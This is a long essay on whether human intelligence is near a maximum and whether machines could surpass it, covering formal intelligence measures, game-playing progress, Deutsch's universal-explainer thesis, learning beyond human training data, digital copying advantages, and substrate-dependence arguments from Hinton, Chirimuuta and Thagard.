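Because rewards have an upper limit, so does the score. AIXI, an agent designed by Hutter, reaches that limit. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can carry out the calculation in a finite time. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that Google's self-driving car would be a safer driver than AIXI, because AIXI starts out knowing nothing about the Earth in particular.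 Google's car would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving.

A result in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) implies that a machine does not need uncomputable parts to come close to the maximum. The paper proves that if two policies agree for long enough, their scores can differ only slightly, because later rewards count for so little. For example, if each reward counts 1% less than the one before, two policies that agree for the first 1,000 steps differ in score by less than one part in 20,000. A finite table could list what AIXI would do in every situation it might meet in those steps, and an ordinary computer could look up the answers. The table would be impossible in practice, since it would need more than 10³⁰⁰ entries even if the agent received only one bit of information at each step, and nobody knows how to fill it in. Building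 the machine from a different material would not solve either problem.

### Why the formula cannot rank us

Nobody has calculated a human's score, which would depend heavily on the choice of reference machine. A toy example with only three environments shows why.

| Environment | Complexity on machine 1 | Complexity on machine 2 | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 2 bits | 10 bits | 0.9 | 0.5 |
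| Card game | 5 bits | 5 bits | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Market | 10 bits | 2 bits | 0.2 | 0.9 |

On machine 1, the maze has a weight of 1/4 and the market has a weight of 1/1,024, so agent A scores 0.23 and agent B scores 0.15. On machine 2, these weights are swapped, so A scores 0.06 and B scores 0.25. B is now the more intelligent agent, although both agents behave as before.

The choice of reference machine matters here because a difference of eight bits in complexity changes an environment's importance by a factor of 256. Mathematicians often ignore this choice because switching machines changes the complexity of anything by at most a fixed number of bits.

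Leike and Hutter show how much the choice of reference machine can matter. We can choose one that gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows a certain rule, such as always pressing the left-hand button, but never gives another reward once the agent breaks the rule. With this machine, even AIXI will keep pressing the button unless it expects almost no reward for doing so. They also prove that changing the reference machine used for scoring can bring AIXI's score as close as we like to the minimum, and the score of any computable policy as close as we like to the maximum. They call Legg and Hutter's measure "entirely subjective".

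*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises another problem. Almost all environments have a complexity of more than 100 bits, yet the score depends almost entirely on the simpler ones. An agent could therefore score highly while performing very badly in nearly every environment.

Leike and Hutter also prove that if we include every computable environment, no policy does at least as well as another in all of them and better in some. However foolish a policy is, some environment gives it more reward than the alternatives. We therefore can't avoid the weights by ranking agents this way, and to compare people with machines we have to choose the tasks that matter to us.

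### How long machines took to cross the human range

If people were near the maximum at some task, machines' progress on it should slow as they approached the best human performance and stop soon after. Games are a good test because they have clear scores and a long history. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* reports how long programs took to cross some or most of the human range.

| Game | Starting level | Level reached | Time taken |
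|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | A rating of 1300 (beginners have about 800) | 2800, about the level of a world champion | About 40 years |
| Go | Near beginner | Most of the way to the top professionals | About 25 years |
| Checkers | A respectable amateur, in 1952 | A win against the second-highest-rated player ever, in 1994 | About 40 years |
| Jeopardy! | The weaker champions | Better than the best champion | 2 or 3 years |

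Chess programs now play better than any human. A commenter on Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* pointed out in 2017 that a phone could run a program good enough to beat Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion. The best human players are therefore well below the highest possible level of play. Most adults can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, however, so no machine can do better at that game.

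AI Impacts collected these figures to test a different claim. Yudkowsky argues that the difference in intelligence between a village idiot and Einstein is tiny compared with the difference between the idiot and a mouse, so an AI that reached the idiot's level might overtake Einstein almost at once. Decades of slow progress in chess are evidence against this, but most of the examples are board games, which may not be typical. Part of the chess chart was originally a forecast, although it turned out to be roughly correct.

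AI Impacts suggests that harmful mutations may explain why people with such similar brains differ so much in ability. Breaking a random part of a machine often makes it much worse, but this doesn't mean that the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. The gap between ordinary people and Einstein is therefore weak evidence of how hard it would be to improve on Einstein.

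Slate Star Codex shows that the size of the gap also depends on how we measure it. On a scale that compares brain size with body size, mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. Chimpanzees score five times as high as mice, and humans three times as high as chimpanzees, so the step from mice to chimpanzees looks bigger. But if we subtract the scores instead, that step is 2 points and the step from chimpanzees to humans is 5.

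Machines can cross the last part of the range of human ability quickly, as they did in Go. By September 2015, according to Slate Star Codex, no program had beaten a professional player in a fair game. Six months later, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles, four games to one. Before that, Go programs had improved only gradually, so a long record of slow progress is a poor guide to when machines will surpass the best humans.

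Machines often spend years within the human range, perhaps partly because they are better than people at some parts of a task and worse at others. In 2017, Slate Star Codex suggested that self-driving cars already had faster reflexes than human drivers and didn't get lost, but coped worse with ice or animals running into the road. Overall, they seemed better than the worst drivers and worse than the best. Similarly, long after Deep Blue beat the world champion, people were still better than computers at some parts of chess, and a person working with a computer could do better than either alone. People's lead at some parts of a task shows that machines can improve, but it doesn't show that people are near a maximum.

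### Whether intelligence has a single scale

Such uneven abilities may suggest that it makes no sense to ask whether a machine is more intelligent than a person. Kelly (2017) argues in *The AI Cargo Cult* that intelligence consists of many different abilities, with no single scale that runs from mice through people to machines. A squirrel can remember for years where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but nobody thinks squirrels are more intelligent than we are. Kelly also argues that every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything can't do each thing as well as a specialist.

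Kelly is right that no single number describes all these abilities. But he also asks what evidence there is that humans are not the limit of intelligence, and his own examples help to answer this. He says that calculators already surpass us at arithmetic and that Google's memory surpasses ours. If intelligence is many abilities, being at the maximum would mean being at the maximum of each one, and we clearly aren't at the maximum of arithmetic or memory.

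Machines' abilities can be even more uneven than animals'. The post *Let’s stop making “Intelligence scale” graphs with humans and AI* describes asking Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, for a text of exactly 269 words and getting 401. The same model could write computer programs and speak dozens of languages. No human has this mix of strengths and weaknesses, so the post concludes that people and AI systems shouldn't be placed on the same intelligence scale. But a commenter gave the same task to o3, an OpenAI model, and it succeeded. Failures like this are poor evidence of a lasting limit, but they do show that an AI's skill at one task doesn't reliably predict its skill at another.

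Yudkowsky and Soares answer the objection with an example in *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*. If one person composes better music and another writes better novels, it may be impossible to say which of them is smarter. But if one is better at two thousand things and the other at only one, it would be silly to say that they can't be compared. This seems right, although it leaves many cases undecided. Someone who is better at 1,200 things and worse at 800 is not obviously more intelligent, especially if the 800 matter more.

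Kelly also points out that machines as a group surpass people at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine can do everything an average person can. This offers only limited reassurance, because an employer can buy several machines. AI systems can be even easier to combine. For example, a commenter on the post about graphs noted that ChatGPT was bad at predicting what code would do, but could get the right answer if allowed to run the code in another program.

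Chalmers shows that the argument about surpassing human beings doesn't require a single scale of intelligence. We can replace "intelligence" with a particular ability, such as programming, and ask whether people are near its maximum. He warns that abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines, so a machine could become a far better programmer than any person without becoming any wiser. Anyone who expects machines to surpass us at another ability would then need separate evidence about it.

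## Whether the human level is a threshold or a stopping place

Human intelligence could be special without being near a maximum. Our ancestors may have crossed a threshold between minds that can understand only some things and minds that can understand anything. In that case, machines could surpass us only in speed and memory. Or machines may stop improving at about our level because people build them and write the text they learn from.

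### Deutsch's universal explainers

The best-known defender of a threshold is Deutsch, who also proposed the bold physical thesis. In his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he claims that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that has an explanation. An AI or an alien could be one too, but neither could understand anything permanently closed to us. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, in *David Deutsch*, asked him for his reasons. In outline, Deutsch argued:

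1. The brain is a universal computer. Apart from limits of speed and memory, it can run any program that another computer can run.
2. People can overcome those limits by adding hardware. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, we can use the same technology to speed up our own thinking.
3. If another mind has a special part that gives it insights we lack, that part can only be a computer. We could build a device that sends the same signals to our own brains.
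4. So no other mind can understand anything that we could never understand.

The third step is a reply to the astronomer Martin Rees, who thinks some truths may be as far beyond us as quantum mechanics is beyond apes.

### What universality leaves out

A universal computer runs the programs that people give it, whereas an explainer has to come up with explanations. With enough paper and patience, a person could work through every step of a program containing an alien's physics without understanding the physics, just as the person in Searle's Chinese room follows a program without understanding Chinese.

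Deutsch could answer that we should install the alien's program in the brain itself. But he also thinks an ape could have a fully human intellect if someone made intricate changes to its neurons, so the first three steps apply to apes as well as people. If apes as they are now can't understand quantum mechanics, we could likewise be unable to understand alien physics. To rule this out, Deutsch needs a separate reason to think the human mind already contains everything a universal explainer needs, and the analogy with computers doesn't provide one.

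Nobody could give an example of an idea that no human can think of, so a supporter of the threshold view can't rule out such ideas by pointing out that we have never met anything we couldn't eventually understand. The supporter can't settle the question by pointing out that we can work out what any animal is doing and why, either, because we would also understand octopuses if we were merely much cleverer than they are.

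Universality also concerns only what a computer can do given enough time and memory. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, and Deutsch concedes that we couldn't solve some versions of it in the age of the universe. Thirty cities have about 4 × 10³⁰ possible round trips. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 10,000 times the age of the universe to check them all. Better methods can solve much larger problems, so a mind that found such a method would have a huge practical advantage over one that didn't, even if both could run the same programs.

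Speed matters just as much. A language model with eight billion weights does roughly eight billion multiplications for each word or piece of a word it produces. A person doing one multiplication every ten seconds would take about 2,500 years to produce the first word. By the behavioural definition, this difference in speed is an enormous difference in intelligence, because most goals have deadlines, though Deutsch would call it a difference of degree.

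Deutsch relies on extra hardware to close such gaps, and Patel doubted that anyone could expand a brain so easily. Even if someone could, a person who thought a million times faster would be far above the present human level. So machines could far surpass ordinary people even if Deutsch's theory is true.

Patel also asked about differences between people, citing a survey in which 21% to 24% of Americans were at the lowest level of literacy and could not, for example, add up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch said that they too could learn about quantum computing if they acquired the right background, much as his relatives quickly learned new languages when they had to emigrate. He attributed the difference to software, meaning ideas and culture. Patel objected that identical twins raised in different families have very similar IQs. Deutsch suggested that some unknown trait might lead both sets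 of parents to treat the twins alike. This is possible, but if every failure to understand counts as missing software, it is hard to see what evidence about people could refute Deutsch's theory.

### The gap between humans and chimpanzees

Deutsch's theory implies that our ancestors acquired a new general ability that other animals lack completely. Patel offered the counterexample of a cat that works out how to open a door by jumping onto the handle, without having seen another cat do it. Deutsch replied that an inherited program could produce this behaviour, just as one lets a wolf dodge trees it has never seen. He thinks telling a story around a campfire requires much less sophisticated programming than these behaviours but does require creativity.

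The main rival account is that people are only somewhat cleverer than chimpanzees but much better at learning from one another, so knowledge accumulates. Magnus Vinding similarly argues in *When Machines Improve Machines* that our ability to achieve goals depends heavily on culture and tools. He says that if everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, our cars would go no faster and our power stations would produce no more energy.

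If people were slightly better at learning from each other, their society could accumulate much more knowledge. As a toy example, suppose each generation invents five new techniques and passes on 90% of those it inherited. The stock will settle at about 50 techniques, because at that point each generation loses as many as it invents. If each generation passes on 99% instead, the stock will settle at about 500.

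Some of the best evidence for a new ability comes from chimpanzees that grew up among people, because access to human culture was not enough for them to master language. In the late 1940s, Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki in their home, and she learned to say only about four words. Her vocal tract was part of the problem, but even chimpanzees that learned more than a hundred words in sign language never came close to a child's grammar.

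The evidence for accumulated culture is also good. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees and two-year-old children. The two groups scored about equally on problems involving space, quantities and causes, but the children did about twice as well on problems that involved learning from or understanding others. The cultural account predicts this result, though two-year-olds are still developing.

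Adults without the right cultural knowledge can also be helpless. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved to death in a part of Australia where the Yandruwandha people lived well. They ate a plant called nardoo, but probably didn't know how to prepare it safely. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha looked after him.

The two accounts are compatible, since learning so much from others may require a new ability. Viki's case suggests that some inherited difference matters, and the explorers' deaths suggest that individual intelligence explains less of our success than we might think.

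If a new general ability explains most of the gap, AI systems that lacked it could improve for years without matching people, then advance suddenly when they acquired it. What happened next would depend on whether Deutsch is right that no further ability of this kind exists. If culture explains most of the gap, an AI could learn much of what makes people capable from their writing. It could also pass on everything it learned by copying its weights, whereas every human generation has to learn from the beginning.

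However, the cultural account also raises the standard for surpassing humanity as a whole. A machine could easily beat any one person and still be much less capable than a civilisation of people with all their tools. Vinding stresses that our machines already contribute to that civilisation's abilities, so he doubts that an AI would suddenly become vastly more capable than people using the same technology. But his argument gives little reason to expect machines to stop at the level of an individual.

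### The builder's limit

Chalmers mentions another objection to the conclusion that machines will surpass us, which is that greater intelligence may be possible but our ability to create intelligence may stop at exactly the human level. He finds this implausible but doesn't rule it out.

A user of an online forum suggested that AI progress might slow near the human level because humans are building it. If Martians were building AI, their progress might slow near the Martian level instead, so neither level would be special in itself. The user gave a less than 20% chance that the best AI would stay at roughly the human level for at least fifty years, but thought a stall at any other level was even less likely.

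This answers the objection that a stall at exactly our level would be a strange coincidence. But people often build machines that can do what their makers can't. Deep Blue's engineers couldn't have beaten the world chess champion themselves. They didn't need to know the best move in every position, because they could see which version of the program won more games. Testing an answer is often easier than finding it, as it is with a sudoku.

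Builders have more trouble when they can't test the result. A programmer can check in seconds whether a program sorts a list correctly, but nobody can quickly tell which of two plans will be better for a country in fifty years. A limit set by the builders' own abilities is therefore more plausible for tasks like planning a country's future than for chess or programming.

The builder is also usually a team with tools, rather than one person. Vinding quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who describes how Intel designs its microprocessors with large teams of people and computers. Faster chips make those computers more powerful, which helps the teams design the next chips. If machines can't exceed the level of their builders, the limit is the level of the whole team with its tools, which is well above any individual's.

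Naam draws a more cautious lesson from Intel, whose growth slowed as it became larger despite this feedback. AI could follow a similar path if each improvement made the next one harder. Chalmers gives the example of a 10% increase in intelligence followed by increases of 5% and 2.5% in the next two generations. If the first increase started from the human level and the pattern continued, machines would never be more than about 21% above us. But if each increase were nine-tenths of the one before, they would eventually reach about 2.65 times our level. These figures are only an illustration, because they assume that we can measure intelligence on a single scale. Diminishing returns could stop progress a little above the human level or far above it, depending on how quickly the returns diminish.

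In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) disputes the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than an average person. He argues that Chalmers and Bostrom rely on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth. Someone could accept his criticism and still expect machines to surpass people slowly or by a smaller amount.

### Learning from human work

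A language model starts by learning to predict text, most of which people wrote. If it only learns to do what people would do, its skill might level off at the human level. Similarly, a program that perfectly predicted the moves of weak chess players and played them would be a weak player too.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested whether a model could play chess better than the players it learned from. They trained several small language models to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1500. The models received the moves as text, without the rules of chess, a picture of the board or the players' ratings.

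The results depended on a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, a model chooses each move about as often as it predicts the players it learned from would. Close to 0, it almost always chooses the move to which it gives the highest probability. At 0.001, the first two models reached ratings of about 1500. A player rated 1500 should score about 95% against one rated 1000, so the first model was far better than anyone it had learned from.

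The improvement comes from a kind of majority vote. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a position, while the other 60% divide equally among six different mistakes. A model that plays each move as often as the players do will be right 40% of the time, but one that always picks the most popular move will be right every time. But if the 60% all make the same mistake, the second model will always be wrong.

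Zhang and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified version of this setting, a model at a temperature of 1 can't outperform the best of its sources, because it behaves like an average of them. Lowering the temperature helped most in a small number of positions, presumably where many players blundered in different ways.

But the third model did not exceed a rating of 1500. The stronger players' moves were less varied, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, while a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. They also emphasise that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts can't. The experiment shows that a model can outperform all the players whose games it was trained on, but not that it can keep doing so as those players get stronger.

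A model can also combine what different people know. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, trained language models on statements by simulated experts about a world of invented people and places. In one test, each expert knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. A model that learned from 100 of them answered more than 80% of questions correctly. In another, each expert knew as little as 1% of the facts but wrote mostly about subjects they knew, and with enough experts the model answered almost every question correctly.

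The hardest test required combining facts that no single expert knew. For example, the model might be asked where a book's author was born when one expert knew who wrote the book and another knew where that person was born. The model answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a method that used simple shortcuts. It exceeded 60% when it could write out the intermediate step. These answers were new to every expert, but they followed from what the experts knew between them. Abreu and colleagues say their framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills.

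### Learning from results

A system that learns from results can go further, because the results don't depend on what any teacher knew. The best-known example is AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules of Go and learned by playing against itself. Within days it was strong enough to win 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Vinding cautions that the speed is misleading, since people had spent decades developing the hardware and methods. This is true, but none of those people could play Go as well as it did, and AlphaGo Zero had no human games to copy.

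Language models can learn in a similar way from problems whose answers a program can check. The model tries each problem several times, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of choices that led to correct answers. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches the model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more reliably.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared a small language model with a version that had learned from checked answers. On 120 difficult competition math problems, this training raised the single-attempt success rate from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then let the original model write the solutions, but used the trained model's word wherever the two models' first choices differed. The choices differed about 4% of the time, and substituting the trained model's words recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Just making the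 original model begin with "Alright" recovered 35%.

The original model could therefore already do most of the work, but it often went wrong at a few important points. This doesn't prove that the training taught it nothing new. A grandmaster and a good club player may agree on most moves in a game, but the few where they differ can decide who wins.

There is a clearer reason why this kind of training can get stuck. In a common method, the model learns from the difference between each attempt's score and the average for the same problem:

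advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are correct. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.7, which makes its choices more likely, and each wrong one has an advantage of about −0.6. If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the kind of problem where learning would help most. (Programs add a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.)

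In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured the share of problems that five models could solve at least once in 256 attempts. Standard training lowered this share by an average of 0.5 percentage points, even when it made single attempts more accurate. They then gave the models a few worked solutions to problems at the edge of their ability and continued training them on checked answers. After three rounds, the share was 9.8 percentage points higher than for the original models.

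This is good evidence that training can extend what a model can do, but some of the new ability may have come from the worked solutions. It is weaker evidence that a model can surpass the best human experts by itself. The models were also small, and larger ones that train for longer may behave differently. Cai and colleagues mention other research in which longer, carefully controlled training extended a model's abilities.

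AlphaGo Zero played against itself, so it avoided failing repeatedly and learning nothing. One side won every game, so there was always something to learn, and its opponent improved at the same rate. Mathematics has no equally simple equivalent, although people can supply problems that gradually get harder. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes systems that generate more of their own practice and feedback, while people still supply goals, initial data, tools and independent checks.

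Vinding doubts that learning by trial and error will reach every human ability, because it has succeeded in tasks where feedback is easy to get. This is a good reason to expect uneven progress. But people also struggle to improve at tasks where they rarely find out whether they were right, such as planning for a country's distant future. Scarce feedback may limit machines at these tasks, but that doesn't imply they will stop at the human level.

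## How the material affects the prospect of surpassing humans

AlphaGo Zero's designers could give it millions of practice games because its opponent was a copy of itself. A machine made from non-computational parts might match a person but still be very hard to improve or copy. Whether machines surpass us therefore depends partly on how people make the first ones that match us.

### Methods that people can extend

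Chalmers expects AI to lead fairly soon to AI+, his name for an artificial system more intelligent than the most intelligent human. He relies on the idea of an extendible method, which is a way of making intelligence that people can easily improve to get more intelligence. His argument is:

1. If there is AI, it will come from an extendible method.
2. If it comes from an extendible method, we will soon be able to extend the method.
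3. Extending the method will yield AI+.

It follows that, absent defeaters, AI will lead to AI+ within decades. The second and third premises are true by the definition of an extendible method, so the dispute is about the first.

Some methods of making a human-level intelligence aren't extendible. The usual method is to have a baby, and Chalmers notes that having better sex would not make our babies geniuses. Genetic engineering might one day make reproduction extendible. Brain emulation has a similar problem, because a more accurate emulation of a taxi driver would behave more like her but wouldn't be any cleverer. Writing a program, training a learning system and evolving one inside a computer all look extendible, because engineers can nearly always improve a program or a learning algorithm.

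Chalmers adds that a non-extendible method could help people find an extendible one. For example, engineers could run emulated brains on faster computers or in large groups, modify them, or study them to learn how intelligence works. He treats speed and intelligence as separate, so he would not count a faster emulation as AI+, though it would be more intelligent by the behavioural definition.

Much of this help would be missing if intelligence needed Penrose's uncomputable process. Suppose a laboratory got the process to work by growing something close to brain tissue. Nobody could move the tissue to a faster computer, or make a thousand copies and change one connection in each. Scientists could study it, but they can already study ordinary brains. An uncomputable device could still be extendible if physicists understood the process and built the device from parts they could adjust one at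 a time.

Chalmers also supports the first premise with the history of information technology, in which almost every product soon becomes obsolete. That history is mostly about digital electronics, so it is good evidence that people would improve a digital AI but much weaker evidence that they would improve a dish of neurons.

Another route is to enhance existing brains with drugs, genetic changes or implants. Chalmers counts a person whose thinking relies partly on an implanted computer as artificial, so an intelligent enough one would be AI+. But he thinks enhancement would be at best a first stage, because he expects living tissue to limit the speed of such people, and the brain's layout may limit them too.

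### Bostrom's ten advantages

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom lists ten advantages that digital minds could have over ours. The table summarises the list, which AI Impacts reproduces in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*.

| Advantage | People | Digital machines |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the parts | Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second | Processors take about 2 billion steps a second |
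| Speed of signals | Up to 120 metres per second | Up to 300 million metres per second |
| Number of parts | Somewhat fewer than 100 billion neurons | Enough to fill a warehouse or more |
| Storage | Four or five items in working memory, and perhaps a billion bits in long-term memory | Even a cheap smartphone holds about a hundred times as many bits |
| Reliability and lifespan | Brains tire within hours and decline within decades | Processors do neither, and engineers can add millions of sensors |
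| Editing | Changing a living brain is slow and difficult | Engineers can change a setting and run the program again |
| Copying | Each baby starts out knowing nothing its parents learned | A copy knows everything the original knew |
| Shared goals | People in groups want different things | Copies can all have the same goal |
| Shared memory | Teaching takes years | Copies can exchange files |
| New abilities | Brains have special machinery for vision but not for engineering | Engineers could add special machinery for engineering or programming |

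Signal speed limits how large a mind can be while still working as a single unit. Suppose a signal must cross the system and return within ten milliseconds. A nerve signal moving at 120 metres per second can travel only 60 centimetres each way in that time, so a brain could be no wider than that. Bostrom calculates that an electronic system with the same delay could be the size of a dwarf planet.

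Speed and size, which he counts among the advantages of digital minds, come from using electricity or light, whether the machine is digital or analogue. Babbage's Analytical Engine would have been digital, but its wheels would have turned far more slowly than neurons fire. The currents in Dillavou and colleagues' self-adjusting circuit, which is analogue, settle in about a millionth of a second. Exact copying and editing do depend on being digital, because they require information to be stored as discrete symbols, which a machine can read and write without error.

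Copying is probably the greatest advantage on the list. Training a second doctor takes about as long as training the first, but a trained language model can simply be copied. One with eight billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes, which a fast internet connection can send in about two minutes. According to AISafety.info, training a model takes so much computing power that the same computers can then run a huge number of copies. Kaj Sotala, who has written about the advantages of digital minds, points out that such minds could also move to better hardware, whereas people cannot drastically upgrade their brains.

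Being digital is not enough for minds to share memories or think faster. Bostrom notes that two minds can exchange memories directly only if they store them in the same format, so the first emulated brains would probably have to talk to each other as we do. AISafety.info says that a computer could do the same thinking in a millionth of the time only if it had a million times the computing power.

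Yudkowsky and Soares go much further in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, saying that the laws of physics permit geniuses who think at least tens of thousands of times faster than people, never sleep, copy themselves and trade experiences. This may well be true, but depending on its material, a mind might have the speed without being able to copy itself, or might have neither ability.

### Mortal computation

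Geoffrey Hinton, one of the researchers who introduced backpropagation, has described how a machine could lose the ability to be copied. *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (Hinton, 2023) begins with the separation of software from hardware. Manufacturers use precise methods, and computers use a lot of energy, so that the same program runs identically on different chips. Hinton calls such a program immortal. He said in a 2025 lecture, summarised in the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, that a network can survive the total destruction of its hardware as long as somebody has stored its weights.

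A machine that learns could do without the separation of software from hardware. No two analogue circuits are exactly alike, and a learning circuit could adapt to its own peculiarities while using very little power. But the settings it learned would suit only that circuit, and its knowledge would be lost when the circuit broke. Hinton calls this mortal computation.

The two-transistor version of Dillavou and colleagues' circuit shows why copying fails. With an input of 0.43 V, it gives the correct output of 0.31 V when transistor A conducts about 2.6 times as well as transistor B. Suppose we copy both gate voltages to a second circuit, where A conducts 20% less well at the same voltage and B 20% better. A now conducts only about 1.7 times as well as B, so the output is 0.27 V. A little more training could correct this, so copying would still give the second circuit a head start. In a large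 network, the errors can build up, as they did when Wright and colleagues copied settings from a digital model to a real crystal.

Digital copies can also pool what they learn. Suppose a particular weight is 0.50 in two copies of a network. One copy trains on medical textbooks, which raises the weight by 0.04, and the other trains on legal cases, which raises it by 0.02. If both copies adopt the average change of 0.03, each learns something from texts that only the other trained on. Hinton says that thousands of copies can do this at once, which is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. The method works because a weight of 0.53 has the same effect in every copy, which would not be true of two analogue circuits that had each adapted to their own quirks.

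A mortal machine can pass on its knowledge only by teaching a younger machine to imitate its outputs. Hinton describes education as "a slow and painful process". An answer chosen from a thousand options conveys at most ten bits. The 16-gigabyte model contains 128 billion bits, so conveying all of them would take about 13 billion answers. The younger machine wouldn't need every bit, but it would still need a great many answers.

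Hinton also says that backpropagation works much better at large scales than any learning procedure yet found for analogue hardware. He concludes that large-scale digital computation is probably far better than biological computation at acquiring knowledge, and may soon be much more intelligent than us. His argument is convincing about how quickly knowledge can spread, but it doesn't show that a mortal machine must be less intelligent than a person. Einstein's knowledge was mortal in Hinton's sense, and a mortal machine could be cleverer than Einstein, but its makers couldn't duplicate it by copying a file.

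A "mortal" computation can still be computable. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (Kleiner, 2024) distinguishes two readings of Hinton. On the first, a mortal computation is an ordinary Turing computation that no outside programmer fully knows. On the second, it escapes some of the constraints on Turing machines. Hinton's point about copying requires only the first. A laptop could simulate the two-transistor circuit accurately enough if somebody measured both transistors, but measuring billions of them would be much harder.

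Some machines might not survive being switched off. *Life as Plasmas* (Hinrichs, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026) discusses dust grains that form spirals in an electrically charged gas while power flows and scatter as soon as it stops. Anyone can pause a simulation of the dust indefinitely. The paper is about what makes something alive, but a machine that stored its memories in such patterns would lose them in a power cut.

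### Why evolution may have tied thought to living cells

Hinton's low-power machines would give up easy copying in exchange for energy. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argues that evolution made a similar exchange, and that digital computers are therefore very unlikely ever to have human-like intelligence. Chirimuuta (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, sets aside whether a computer could reproduce the brain in principle and asks whether anyone could afford to do it. She calls a system practically medium independent if it meets two conditions:

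- People could feasibly run a formal description of the system in a fundamentally different material.
- The description is rich enough to account for all the system's known abilities.

A system is practically medium dependent if engineers could not build an equivalent from other materials. Laptops are not medium dependent in this sense, because engineers could build equivalent machines from other materials, however difficult the work. Neither are most analogue computers. For example, one uses a metal disc to do calculus, and a rigid plastic disc would work just as well. Analogue machines are therefore mortal only if they rely on the peculiarities of their own parts.

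Her argument that the brain fails is roughly this:

1. Brains are expensive to run, so evolution favoured those that processed information cheaply.
2. The cheapest way to process information is to use as many of a material's own physical properties as possible.
3. The more of these properties a system uses, the harder it is to reproduce in a different material.
4. The brain is therefore very likely to be practically medium dependent.

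She illustrates the second step with a person who signals by moving a forearm. If only "up" and "down" count, each signal conveys one bit. If an observer can distinguish 16 angles, the same arm conveys four bits per signal. But the second code suits things that move like an arm, and it would not work with an ordinary light switch.

Some of the brain's useful material properties are chemical. Neurons do much of their signalling through local chemical reactions that use little energy, and each neuron has a set of chemical sensors. Artificial neural networks leave out nearly all of this, so Chirimuuta thinks they cannot account for all of the brain's abilities. A simulation that included the chemistry might, but she expects it would need far too much computing. Digital computers also use energy to keep their own physical properties from interfering, for example by running fans so that heat doesn't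 turn a 0 into a 1.

Chirimuuta quotes an estimate that a brain runs on about 17 watts and a large computing cluster on about 2 megawatts. The cluster uses about 120,000 times as much power, which is five orders of magnitude rather than the "up to six" in the passage she quotes. However, a cluster can run many copies of a model at once, so it isn't equivalent to one mind. If it were running 10,000 copies, each would use 200 watts, about as much as 12 brains.

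Her argument is compatible with the physical Church–Turing thesis. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) lists that thesis, applied to the brain, as one of three separate claims behind the usual computational case for substrate independence. Even if all three are true, simulating a brain could require more resources than anyone could provide.

The argument is weakest where it infers what thinking requires from how evolution saved energy. A neuron may use some quirk of its chemistry to do with little energy what a simpler device could do with more. Chirimuuta accepts that neuroscientists disagree about how much detail a model of the brain can omit, and she cites a very simplified model of part of the cortex that performed surprisingly well. She also says that more work is needed to estimate how much computing a chemical simulation of a neural circuit would take. Without that estimate, we can't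 tell whether such a simulation would need a few more power stations or more energy than the Sun gives out.

Figures in Sandberg (2016), *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, show that the power needed to simulate a brain depends heavily on the level of detail. A standard model of the electrical currents in a neuron takes about 1,200 arithmetic operations to simulate one millisecond, while a simplified model takes 13. A graphics chip of the time used about 0.04 billionths of a joule per operation. For 100 billion neurons with 8,000 synapses each, applying the detailed model to every synapse would take about 40 gigawatts, the output of about 40 large nuclear reactors. Applying it once per neuron would take about 5 megawatts, and applying the simplified model once per neuron would take about 50 kilowatts. None of these figures includes the brain's chemistry or the energy needed to move data around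 the computer.

### Thagard's energy argument

The philosopher Paul Thagard argues against substrate independence in *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism* (2022). He reasons that real information processing depends on energy, and energy depends on materials, so information processing depends on materials too.

He admits that this is not a strict proof, because "depends on" may not carry over from one step to the next. A reading lamp depends on electricity, which depends on a power station, but the lamp works equally well whether the station burns gas or uses wind. Also, substrate independence means that many materials could support a mind, not that a mind could exist without any material or energy. The fact that every material needs energy therefore doesn't refute it.

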